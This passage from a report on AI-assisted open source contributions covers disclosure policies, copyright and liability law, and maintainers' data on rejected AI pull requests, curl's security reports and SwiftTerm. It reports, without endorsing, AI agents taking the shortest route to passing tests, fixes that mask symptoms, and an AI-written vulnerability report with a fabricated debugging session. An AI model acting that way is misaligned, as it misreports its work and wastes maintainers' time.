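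Deno's approach gives contributors a reason to disclose AI use, since disclosure carries no official penalty and staying silent is risky. But it depends on maintainers recognising AI-written code, and a contributor they wrongly suspect can hardly prove that no AI was involved. Individual reviewers may also trust a labelled patch less, despite the promise of no penalty.

Other projects have stopped asking contributors to disclose AI use. The developers of the database ClickHouse regard AI as a normal tool, like a keyboard, and leave disclosure to the contributor. The developers of Goose, an AI agent, say it would be odd if a contributor hadn't used AI. If Airlie's guess about the kernel is anywhere near right, contributing without AI may soon be unusual in many projects, and reviewers would then learn almost nothing from a yes-or-no label.

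### What researchers have measured

Studies of accepted pull requests offer some support for the fear that disclosing AI use hurts a contribution's chances. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) cites an earlier finding that projects merge a significantly smaller share of pull requests created by AI agents than of those created by people. In its own analysis, the submitter's attributes best predicted whether a project merged a pull request, whether a person or an agent had written it. Human-written pull requests with more review activity were more likely to be merged, while agent-written ones with more review activity were less likely to be.

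None of this isolates the effect of disclosure. Agents may write worse code or attempt different tasks, so reviewers might reject more of their work even without a label. A proper test would give reviewers the same patch with and without a disclosure. *Plausible Is Not Enough* calls for similar controlled experiments on whether a summary of the code's origin or a statement of ownership changes reviewers' decisions.

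Research on compliance has a similar gap. Many contributors evidently don't disclose AI use, but the available studies count disclosures without knowing how many there should have been. An early study, *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2025), searched more than 200,000 GitHub repositories for developers' mentions of using generative AI and found 1,292, in just 156 repositories. Few projects had a policy at the time, so the count is better read as a baseline for voluntary disclosure than as evidence of rule-breaking.

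*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) comes closer because it considers whether projects ask about AI use. The researchers searched commit messages and pull requests from 11 quantum computing projects and 8 other scientific projects written in Python. Three of the quantum projects and all eight of the others ask about AI in the form contributors fill in when opening a pull request. The median share of 2026 pull requests containing a disclosure was 0.43% for the quantum projects and 4.56% for the others.

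Asking for disclosure may well increase it, but the two groups could also differ in how much their contributors use AI. Even in the group where every project asked, the median disclosure rate was below one pull request in twenty. The researchers treat these figures as a lower bound on actual AI use.

One very diligent person can also make a project's compliance look better than it is. In one project, half of all commits from 2026 disclosed AI use, but a single maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits with a disclosure.

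Researchers would need an independent measure of AI use to turn such counts into a compliance rate. Hora and colleagues cite estimates that close to 30% of projects on GitHub, and 76% of new ones, had adopted coding agents by early 2026. These are shares of projects, so they can't serve as the expected share of pull requests that involve AI. Hora and colleagues also note that large-scale research on AI-assisted contributions depends on the traces that disclosure rules produce. Such research would miss contributors who leave no trace, the group a compliance study most needs to find.

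## What legal liability does the submitter take on?

Submitters who don't disclose their use of AI still sign off their patches, and projects hold them responsible for what they send. "Responsible" can mean that maintainers will blame the submitter if something goes wrong, or that a court can order the submitter to pay. A project can use a written policy to establish whom maintainers will blame, but it has much less control over legal liability.

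Under the Linux kernel documentation, a submitter takes "full responsibility" for a patch, but the documentation doesn't specify to whom, or what the submitter would owe if the patch caused harm. To win in court, a claimant needs a recognised legal ground, such as breach of contract, copyright infringement or negligence. A project's policy also can't remove the project's own liability to outsiders. Mastodon's policy makes the submitter "the sole party responsible", but if the maintainers merge a harmful change, an injured user can still try to sue them.

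### A patch that copies someone else's code

Suppose the programmer who fixed the network driver later asks an AI tool for a 200-line function that decodes packets. The tool produces a near copy of a function from a proprietary program that the programmer has never seen. The programmer tests it, signs off and sends the patch. The maintainer merges it, and a router manufacturer ships the new kernel.

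The programmer may have infringed copyright simply by publishing the patch. The Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains that most countries apply strict liability to infringement, so not knowing that the tool had copied something is no defence. The owner would still have to show that copyright protects the function, which it may not if the task left little choice in how to write it. They would also have to show that the similarity came from copying rather than coincidence, which could be difficult without knowing what the model was trained on.

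The owner could sue anyone who copied or distributed the function, including the programmer, the maintainer and the router manufacturer. The FSFE says liability generally falls on whoever distributes the material, meaning the AI tool's user rather than its maker. However, the Law Society of Ireland's *German court's AI ruling 'remarkable'* reports that a Munich court, in a case about songs, regarded the music generator Suno as the main creator of the infringing output because fairly simple prompts had repeatedly produced close copies. A programmer who typed an ordinary request might make a similar argument, but it may not help someone who then published the result.

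In practice the owner would probably pursue the manufacturer, which has money and profited from the code. SCO likewise sued IBM first. But a claim can still harm an individual who doesn't lose in court. Bonzini warned QEMU's developers that "even an unfounded dispute would be a long-lasting distraction" from their work.

The sign-off adds little to the owner's case, because the owner could sue the programmer without it. It isn't a defence either, since the owner never agreed to the DCO. It is mainly useful as evidence of who submitted the code, when, and what they claimed about it. US courts can consider an infringer's knowledge when they set some damages, so an honest sign-off might reduce them a little and a knowingly false one could increase them.

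The project or the manufacturer might try to recover its losses from the programmer. The DCO would be a weak basis for this because it contains no promise to compensate anyone. Under clause (b), the signer vouches for the licence of earlier work only to the best of their knowledge, so an honest mistake about that licence doesn't necessarily make the statement false. Clause (a) is riskier because the signer states, without that qualification, that they have the right to submit the code. No court appears to have held a submitter liable for a false sign-off in a reported case.

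A contributor licence agreement can provide a firmer legal basis for holding the submitter liable. The Apache Software Foundation's agreement is a contract in which individuals state that each contribution is their original creation. But they supply their work "as is", and the foundation doesn't expect them to support it.

### What a US court decided about Copilot

US judges came closest to ruling on AI-reproduced code in September 2026, in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (Miller, 2026). Programmers who had published open source code on GitHub sued the company, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over the coding tools Copilot and Codex. Their complaint included examples of Copilot reproducing their code "essentially verbatim". They said the tools left out the originals' copyright notices and licence terms.

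The programmers relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids people to remove or alter this kind of information under certain conditions. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that they faced a substantial risk of injury. But it rejected the claim because, by the programmers' own account, Copilot created new works that had never contained the notices, so it hadn't removed them.

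The ruling does not establish that AI-generated code is legally safe. The programmers' only other remaining claims were for breach of contract, so the court didn't decide whether a near copy infringes copyright in the ordinary way. CCIA, a technology industry association, had filed a brief supporting the winning side, but its *Doe v. Github* (2026) acknowledges that AI-generated code can still lead to liability, and that close similarity can be circumstantial evidence that somebody removed a notice.

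The defendants also made the tools and didn't submit the output to a project. A contributor who had an agent rewrite a licensed file and dropped its copyright notice might be in a worse position than GitHub, because the notice would have been removed from an existing copy.

### Code that nobody owns

AI output that copies nothing raises a different problem, because it may have no copyright owner. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright protects AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. The Office says that writing prompts isn't enough, but creatively modifying or arranging the output can be. It adds that a larger human-written work doesn't lose its protection because it includes some AI-generated material.

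US courts have since agreed that a machine can't be the author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture, naming his AI system as its author. An appeals court ruled against him in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*.

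Kühn (2026) argues in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear LLM-Backed AI Case Regarding Copyright* that the effect on open source is probably small. Thaler had given up any claim based on his own contribution, whereas most contributors start with a large existing codebase, have an agent change it, and then rework the result. The appeals court wrote that people can hold copyright in work they make with AI assistance. But Kühn's argument depends on the reworking, because a submitter who sends an agent's output unchanged has a much weaker claim to be its author.

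It is less clear how far a person can earn copyright by refining prompts. *Allen v. Perlmutter*, which raises this question, was still pending in Colorado in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). In Europe, a Prague court found in 2023 that writing a prompt generally doesn't make someone an author. Judges in Munich refused to protect three AI-generated logos but left open the possibility that repeated prompting could reflect a person's creativity. Under British and Irish law, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who makes the arrangements for it, though British courts haven't yet applied this rule to LLMs.

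If nobody holds copyright in the packet-decoding function, the programmer doesn't need permission to submit it, but the project can't enforce its licence on it. This matters most under copyleft licences such as the kernel's GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to keep it under the same terms. A competitor could use the function, though not the rest of the driver, without meeting that condition.

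The FSFE compares software to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures. The Copyright Office protected its text and the arrangement of its pictures, but not the pictures themselves. By analogy, a developer who designs a program's structure may own the program as a whole but not every function in it.

An unowned function and an infringing one therefore affect the DCO differently. The signer certifies a right to submit the code, which doesn't require owning its copyright. Someone who only typed a request may find it awkward to claim under clause (a) that they created an unowned function even in part, but submitting it violates no one's copyright. The copied function has an owner who hasn't given permission, so the programmer's claim to have the right to submit it is wrong. The same output can have both problems, since a user may gain no copyright in it while still infringing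 someone else's.

### Red Hat's case for signing, and the objections

Red Hat's *AI-assisted development and open source* argues that contributors can honestly sign the DCO for AI-assisted code. It points out that nobody has ever read the DCO as requiring every line to be the contributor's own creative expression. Contributors routinely sign off code too ordinary for copyright to protect. In Red Hat's view, the signer states that they believe they have the right to submit the code, and maintainers can reasonably expect the signer to have done some due diligence.

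Red Hat accepts that models sometimes reproduce nontrivial parts of their training data, but considers the risk manageable. Where early claims that Copilot copied code held up at all, users had typically tried to make it repeat known code. Red Hat has since seen no credible evidence that popular tools systematically copy enough to raise copyright concerns. It recommends disclosure, human oversight and the use of any feature that flags long matches with existing open source code. It also notes that companies' earlier fears of "laundered" code from human contributors proved unfounded. Red Hat admits that it has a commercial interest in AI's success.

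The point about creative expression seems right, and it addresses the worry that nobody can sign for code that nobody owns. It is a weaker answer to QEMU's original objection that a submitter can't credibly certify material from an unknown source. In the forum thread *A policy on generative AI assisted contributions*, a participant asked how a contributor could check for copyright violations, and how a project could verify the result. In one of the participant's examples, a contributor has an LLM translate a Matlab program into Python for SciPy. That contributor can at least read the original program's licence. In another, the contributor gives the LLM a link to a bug report and asks for a fix, so there is no original to look up.

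Matching tools would help with some of these cases, but a tool that compares suggestions with open source code would miss the proprietary function in the packet-decoding example. The lack of evidence for systematic copying offers some reassurance that copying is infrequent, but less reassurance that anyone would notice a single instance.

### What the Software Freedom Conservancy recommends

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, published *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* in June 2026. The Conservancy advises contributors not to jump to conclusions about whether AI tools strip copyright from code, since courts will need years to decide. It also supports projects that ban AI, but asks them to turn contributors away gently.

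For those who do use AI, the Conservancy considers "Copyleft Everything" the safest approach, since every widely used model was trained on copyleft code. The Conservancy adds that when an agent works on a copyleft project, the changes must carry that project's licence anyway. Choosing a copyleft licence could reduce the harm if a model had reproduced code with a compatible licence. It wouldn't help with the proprietary function, or with code under a copyleft licence that conflicts with the project's.

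The Conservancy also wants contributors to spend substantial time reviewing AI output and to understand it in depth. It wants them to record the tool, its version and how it helped in the commit log, and to archive their prompts and notes. The kernel's maintainers now want far less in a commit, and agreed in October to drop even the one-word AI label. Detailed records could help a submitter show they were careful and help a project find affected code. But they could also count against a submitter whose prompts asked the tool to imitate a particular program.

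### A patch that harms users

The original three-line driver fix, which throws away a rare but valid kind of packet, creates a different legal risk. Suppose a company builds the kernel into a home medical alarm. The driver discards a packet carrying a call for help, and the alarm's owner suffers an injury.

The injured person would most likely sue the company that made or sold the alarm. Depending on the country, the claim might be based on a sales contract, negligence, or product liability law, which can require a manufacturer to pay compensation for a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless.

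The injured person would have a much harder case against the person who submitted the fix. They have no contract, so the most likely claim is negligence. The injured person would have to persuade a court that someone who emailed a free patch to a mailing list owed them a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. A submitter who never read the AI's output would be easier to call careless than one who tested it. A lawyer might cite the kernel's rule on reviewing AI-generated code to show what a careful contributor does. But the maintainers also reviewed the patch, and the company chose the software and should have tested its alarm.

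The sign-off would identify the submitter, but it wouldn't amount to a promise that the fix works, because the DCO doesn't cover quality.

Open source licences also contain disclaimers meant to prevent such claims. Under version 2 of the GPL, the program comes without any warranty and the user bears "the entire risk as to the quality and performance". It also excludes damages claims against copyright holders and anyone who lawfully modifies or redistributes the program. The widely used MIT licence protects authors and copyright holders in a similar way. A project can therefore require a submitter to take full responsibility for a patch, then release it under a licence in which nobody accepts legal responsibility to the user.

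These disclaimers have limits. The GPL's applies only as far as the law permits, and many countries forbid disclaimers of liability for deliberate harm or restrict those for personal injury. A disclaimer also may not bind someone who never accepted the licence, and the alarm's owner may not know that the device contains Linux.

### How EU law treats contributors, stewards and companies

Two recent EU laws place most of the legal burden on companies that sell products. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which regulators will enforce. The new Product Liability Directive updates the rules on compensation for people harmed by defective products and explicitly covers software.

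Under the CRA, manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and most other obligations take effect on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The older rules still apply to earlier products.

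| | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer who contributes to another party's project | Exempt | Exempt if the software is noncommercial |
| Open source steward | Limited duties and no fines | No special category; exempt if it supplies the software noncommercially |
| Company that ships the code in a product | Full duties, with fines for many breaches | Liable for defects, including those in open source components |

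The European Commission explains that the CRA doesn't apply to developers who contribute code to open source software they aren't responsible for. Someone who takes "full responsibility" for one kernel patch is presumably still exempt, because the exemption concerns responsibility for the software as a whole. A developer who makes money from their own project may not be exempt. Software from a nonprofit is generally outside the law if the nonprofit spends all earnings after costs on nonprofit objectives, according to a passage quoted in GitHub's *What the EU's new software legislation means for developers* (2024).

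A steward is an organisation, such as a foundation, that provides sustained support for open source software intended for commercial use. According to Fermigier's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), stewards must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with regulators on request, but they face no fines for any violation. Only organisations can be stewards, so an individual maintainer can't become one.

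Manufacturers have the heaviest duties. If attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in a product, its manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, more details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Fermigier adds that a flaw in an open source component counts only if the product includes the faulty code and can run it. Small companies won't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. From December 2027, manufacturers must also exercise due diligence when they build other people's components, including open source ones, into their products.

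The line between a steward and a manufacturer isn't completely settled. The Commission's July 2026 guidance allows a company to be the manufacturer of a paid edition and the steward of a free edition of the same program. Fermigier points out that the guidance isn't binding and that the English text of the law seems to rule out holding both roles.

The Product Liability Directive excludes open source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supplying software in return for money, or for personal data in some circumstances, can count as commercial. If the maker of the medical alarm builds excluded software into its product, the injured person can hold that company liable for the defect, but not the volunteers who wrote the code. The company can't use a licence or contract to exclude this liability. inno3's *Open Source and AI* warns that the exemptions in EU law rest on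 different criteria, so maintainers need to check each law separately.

### What the submitter actually risks

No publicly known court ruling has held an open source contributor liable for AI-written code. This doesn't prove the risk is negligible, since copying can go unnoticed and parties may settle disputes privately.

The law applies most directly to one of a submitter's three duties, which is to have the right to submit the code. Copyright binds everyone, so a submitter who copies protected code can be liable with or without a sign-off. An individual who contributes faulty code for free mainly risks a rejected patch, closer scrutiny next time or a ban from the project. A court could in principle find them negligent, but the legal risk is much greater for a company that sells a product containing the code.

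Submitters normally have no legal duty to fix a patch they contributed for free, even if a project's policy asks them to. Their reasons to maintain it are almost entirely their reputation and continued access to the project. From December 2027, however, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities in their products for at least five years. If an AI-written driver fix contained a security flaw, a company that shipped it could have a legal duty to deal with the flaw even if the submitter had none.

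## What have maintainers observed?

An unpaid contributor who submits a careless patch mainly risks having it rejected, so accountability rules depend largely on maintainers noticing such patches. Researchers have counted rejected pull requests, METR has run a blind test of AI-written patches, and individual maintainers have described what they receive. The counts mostly cover AI tools from 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the most favourable accounts from maintainers are more recent.

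### Pull requests that maintainers labelled as slop

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. Maintainers often rename or label such pull requests, so the researchers searched titles and labels for "slop", "ai spam" and a few similar terms. They checked all 1,959 matches by hand and removed 173 false ones, which left 1,786 pull requests in 76 repositories.

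The earliest contribution labelled "AI slop" dates from July 2024. Contributors opened at most five a month until September 2025, when they opened 13, and then 50 in October. The number reached 62 in January 2026, peaked at 342 in May, and was almost as high in June and July, when the data end. Part of the rise may reflect the spread of the term "AI slop", because maintainers who had never heard it would not have used it as a label.

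Most of these pull requests were small, with a median of 37 lines changed in two files. A large study of pull requests from before AI coding tools found the same median number of files. Two-thirds linked to an existing issue. A maintainer therefore couldn't have identified most of them by their size or by a missing issue link.

Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 labelled pull requests (0.6%). This rate is weak evidence about AI-written code in general, since maintainers apply the label to work they don't want. Half of the pull requests they closed without merging were closed within about six hours. That measures how soon someone dealt with a pull request, not how long they spent reading it.

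Submitters disclosed their use of AI at the outset in 13.9% of cases, and in another 1.6% after a maintainer asked. These figures are closer to a compliance rate than a simple count of disclosures would be, because the maintainer's judgement substitutes for an independent measure of AI use. They still aren't a true compliance rate, because not every project requires disclosure and maintainers may be more reluctant to call a patch slop if its author has been open about using AI. Maintainers can also mistake a beginner's work for AI output. The researchers find it somewhat reassuring that only 4.1% of submitters protested, although people who had already moved on to another project wouldn't have protested either.

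### The reasons maintainers gave

Raskin and colleagues also recorded why maintainers had flagged or closed each pull request. The table shows the ten most common reasons, and one pull request can have several.

| Maintainer's reason | All 76 repositories | Without the two largest |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
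| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Pointless change | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of an open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Incorrect fix | 64 | 56 |

According to the paper's abstract, maintainers gave no reason for their decision on most of the pull requests, but the paper's table lists 439 such cases, or about a quarter. The researchers suspect that maintainers had grown tired of explaining themselves. The maintainers may also have had a policy of not replying, or have explained their decisions elsewhere.

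Maintainers objected to AI on principle in only nine pull requests. Many of the other reasons they gave were problems the submitter could have found before submitting. Searching the open pull requests would have turned up most duplicates, and building the project would have revealed the 42 build failures that maintainers also cited. Many submitters evidently hadn't done these basic checks, whatever they had promised about reviewing their work.

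The two repositories with the most flagged pull requests are Transformers, a machine learning library from the company Hugging Face, with 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line tools, with 291. Together they account for about 42% of all flagged pull requests and for 339 of the 439 unexplained decisions. In the other 74 repositories, maintainers left their decisions unexplained on only about one in ten flagged pull requests. The median repository had four or five flagged pull requests over the two years.

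Fewer than 1% of the 10,000 repositories had any pull requests that maintainers identified as AI slop, but Raskin and colleagues treat this as a lower bound. Their search missed bad pull requests that maintainers closed without using one of the search terms. It also missed deleted pull requests, and seven disappeared during the study. The true number of AI slop pull requests is probably much higher. But the label doesn't always mean that the code was bad. Click's maintainers closed at least one pull request because the project doesn't allow generative AI at all.

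### More pull requests and fewer merges in 2025

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of labels by studying all pull requests to 294 widely used repositories, except those from bot accounts. The title compares AI slop to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server with requests. The researchers used weekly figures from 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025 as if earlier patterns had continued, then compared the forecast with what happened.

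| Contributors | Pull requests, compared with forecast | Share merged, compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| One-time | +5.8% | −18.2% |
| Returning | +6.9% | −3.5% |

These are relative changes. For people who contributed to a repository only once, the share of contributions merged fell by about nine percentage points, from roughly half to roughly four in ten. Oddly, the overall fall is smaller than the fall in either group. The researchers modelled each series separately, so the figures don't have to add up, but the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about the overall figure.

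Together, the repositories received about 520 more pull requests a week, or fewer than two extra per repository. Nearly all of the extra pull requests came from returning contributors, and only about 25 came from one-time contributors. This doesn't fit well with the common complaint that AI has brought many strangers who send one patch and don't return. Maintainers did, however, become noticeably less willing to merge strangers' pull requests.

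An average can also hide a large change at a few projects. The repository for Kibana, a tool for exploring data, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025.

Afroz and colleagues couldn't see which pull requests involved AI, so they used 2025 as the dividing line because developers widely adopted AI tools that year. But GitHub was also growing, and other habits may have changed. To check their results, they repeated the analysis as if the change had come in January 2024. They found no false effect on pull requests, which supports the main result. They did find one for issues, so their finding that people opened 8.1% fewer issues than expected in 2025 is less reliable.

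The researchers also gathered accounts from blogs, Reddit and a mailing list for people who mentor new contributors. These accounts are far more dramatic than the averages. One mentor wrote that their organisation had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. Others regretted losing a way to teach, because a newcomer's mistakes used to show what they had misunderstood. One mentor wrote that now "it feels like we are doing free work for robots".

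Afroz and colleagues acknowledge that people with bad experiences are more likely to write about them. But the accounts and the averages can both be accurate if the pressure falls mainly on certain projects, as it does in Raskin and colleagues' data.

### Why maintainers reject agents' pull requests

A project may reject a pull request for reasons that have little to do with the code. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started with 9,799 closed pull requests that coding agents had written and at least one person had commented on. Maintainers had merged 63% of them, compared with 0.6% in Raskin and colleagues' study, mostly because the samples differed. Peralta and colleagues looked at agents' work in general, probably including tasks that project members had given to an agent.

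The researchers then read 353 of the rejected pull requests closely:

- In 126 cases (35.7%) the agent had clearly failed. For example, the tests failed or a reviewer said that the change didn't work.
- In 110 cases (31.2%) the cause lay in the project's workflow. The pull request might duplicate another one, have gone stale, or have been only a trial.
- In 117 cases (33.1%) the researchers found no visible reason.

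Peralta and colleagues conclude that counting rejections greatly overstates how often agents fail. That is right for rejections with a known cause in the workflow, but the unexplained ones may or may not be agent failures. If they all were, agent failures would make up 69% of rejections rather than 35.7%, so the lower figure is best read as a minimum.

Submitters can also be at fault for workflow problems, such as sending duplicate changes. A duplicate may contain good code, but a maintainer still has to identify it as a duplicate. The maintainers in Raskin and colleagues' study called 76 duplicates slop. Checking whether somebody has already fixed a bug is part of a submitter's job, with or without AI.

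The share of clear failures varied between agents, from 24% for Devin to 48% for OpenAI's Codex, the two with the most rejected pull requests in the sample. The researchers warn against ranking agents on this basis, because projects use them in different ways. The pull requests come from a dataset first described in 2025, so the agents are well behind current ones.

### Patches that pass the tests

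METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review patches. The maintainers weren't told who or what wrote each patch, because knowing could have influenced their judgment. The patches addressed 95 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that scores an AI model by running tests on the code it writes.

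The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. They approved only 68% of the human-written patches. Reviewers evidently disagree a good deal about what is ready to merge, so a single rejection is weak evidence that a patch is bad.

METR divided each model's approval rate by the 68% baseline, so a model whose patches maintainers approved 34% of the time would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

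The setup put the models at a disadvantage because each had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments as a person would. METR says better prompting could probably fix many of the faults, and doesn't claim that the models could do no better. However, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which worked in the models' favor.

These patches resemble what a maintainer would receive from someone who ran an agent once, saw the tests pass and signed off without reading the code. A submitter who reviewed the code carefully could have caught many problems.

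The newest models in the test were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025. Within the test, moving from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. The result therefore probably understates how well current models would do, though it is hard to say by how much without repeating the test.

### How curl's security reports changed

curl offers a longer view, because Daniel Stenberg has written about its security reports throughout the change from older models to current ones. A security report isn't a patch, but it can also arrive from somebody who has never checked what the AI wrote.

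In 2019, curl's maintainers began paying bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting genuine vulnerabilities. By July 2025 they had paid more than $90,000 for 81 reports. According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), about 20% of the reports received so far that year were AI slop, and only about 5% had proved genuine. Each report occupied three or four people, usually for half an hour but sometimes for up to three hours each, so a worthless report could take up to twelve hours of the team's time.

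In his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg showed a slide about one such report. It described a flaw in a function that didn't exist and a crash that didn't happen, and the debugging session offered as proof was made up.

The maintainers tried to hold reporters accountable for what they submitted. They added a question about AI use to the submission form, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting to using AI after only three or four reports. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked slightly better, but not well enough. Like contributors who send one patch and disappear, many of these reporters had little reputation to lose.

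In January 2026 the project announced the end of the bounty and stopped using HackerOne, the platform that had handled the reports. On his blog, Stenberg blamed AI slop, poorer reports from people, and an apparent wish "to poke holes rather than to help". He had already written in his weekly email of 13 December 2025 that two of that week's six reports were clearly slop, but that people had used AI tools to discover all three of the vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

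The project returned to HackerOne in March, without the bounty, because GitHub's reporting system had not been good enough. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) declared that slop was no longer a problem. Between 15% and 16% of reports were real vulnerabilities, at least as many as before the flood of slop, and far more of the rest identified ordinary bugs. Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

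Ending the bounty may have helped, since it removed the main reason to send in guesses. But better tools probably explain much of the change, because curl's bounty can't explain why reports improved at other projects. When Stenberg asked on social media whether other projects saw the same trend, people from more than two dozen said yes, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel. Stenberg called this poll unscientific, and it may well have attracted people who agreed.

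### Accurate reports and overloaded maintainers

Better reports didn't reduce the work. curl received 18 reports on one day in May, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026. Stenberg's *The pressure* (2026), written about a week later, puts the average at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending almost all his days on the reports, and his wife had raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

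Maintainers can often dismiss an invented bug once they find that the code it describes doesn't exist. For a plausible report, they have to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out which versions it affects and explain it to users. According to Stenberg's slides, this takes hours to days per issue, and better reports take longer. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July so they could recover, which Stenberg called possibly their best decision in a long while.

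Users did benefit. The June release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project. In September a researcher at Anthropic used the company's OSS Scanner, an AI service that searches open source projects for security problems, to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. In rare conditions, the flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed the report within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

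By October, reports were arriving at about ten a day for several days in a row. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would handle all but the most serious reports in public from 26 October, partly so that outsiders could share the work. Two days later, in *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that all of the hundreds of reports from recent months had involved AI. Stenberg judged this mainly from the reports' wording and length, whereas the confirmation rates come from the project's decisions on each report.

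The most detailed count concerns a batch of 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner reported in a single email on 5 November. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner correctly found a problem in 41 of 45 cases but usually misjudged its importance. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the number they confirmed. Users had never run into most of the bugs. The one report that was completely wrong came with a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

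Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right. More often, a person had to analyse the report and write the fix, and 11 of the bugs were still open when Stenberg published the results two weeks later. Accepting all 45 reports and merging the patches unread would have fixed some real bugs but added at least one security hole.

curl's pull requests haven't improved as clearly as its security reports. In Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026, he described a steep rise over the previous month in pull requests made with AI, of uneven quality. Many contributors pasted in long AI-written explanations instead of replying in their own words, and he suspected that some did so because they didn't understand the change. The maintainers responded by letting each contributor have only two pull requests open at a time, whether or not they use AI.

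### Better patches at SwiftTerm

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, and is much happier with the patches he now receives. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that about 80% of the project's pull requests now involve AI. He bases both this estimate and his account of how the patches have changed on impressions rather than a count.

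He first saw AI-written fixes in other people's copies of the code, before anyone submitted any to him. Most hid a symptom without fixing the underlying fault. In one copy, somebody had apparently run an agent on every open issue, and none of its fixes was worth merging. He writes that over the past year AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark".

De Icaza thinks the larger gain is that users who once would only have reported a bug now send a patch. Maintainers have long answered complaints with "patches welcome", knowing that few people would learn an unfamiliar codebase to write one. Even a flawed patch gives him a place to start, and he thinks a pull request is a better guide to what needs fixing than his own list of ideas, because somebody ran into the problem in real use and cared enough to work on it.

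This differs from the judgement in METR's test, where a patch had to be ready to merge. De Icaza accepts that the first version often needs work, since agents tend to take the shortest route to a passing test. Before reading a patch line by line, he has Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 review it, at his own expense. These reviews often find design faults and rare side effects that would take him hours to trace. His good results therefore depend on newer models for both writing and reviewing patches, and on a maintainer with decades of experience who is willing to do part of the submitter's job. A project with hundreds of open pull requests might not be able to review them this way, and he concedes that it is hard to scale.

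He has also met contributors who don't understand what they send. He calls them "promptsplainers" because they paste a reviewer's comments into a chatbot and post whatever comes back. He writes that even an occasional promptsplainer can infuriate a maintainer, but he would rather require submitters to understand and test their work than restrict the tools.

The maintainers of the Godot game engine rejected a small bug fix from De Icaza himself under such a restriction, after he disclosed that he had used AI. The fix had already been tested in production and was one of roughly 60 to 80 improvements that his team keeps in its own copy of Godot. This is one contributor's account of a dispute, but it is an example of useful work lost to a restriction. Counts of slop leave out such losses because nobody records the good patches that people decide not to send.

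SwiftTerm has received better patches, but some submitters still don't take responsibility for maintaining their code, or even for finishing it. When someone opens a pull request for a critical bug and then disappears, de Icaza may clean up the code and merge it himself.

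## Is the human sign-off real oversight or a rubber stamp?

When de Icaza finishes an abandoned patch, he does work that its submitter was supposed to do. Projects that hold submitters responsible hope the prospect of blame will make them check a patch before sending it, but maintainers can't see whether it does. A rubber stamp, meaning an approval given without checking, looks the same in the commit history as a careful approval.

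A sign-off works as oversight when four conditions hold:

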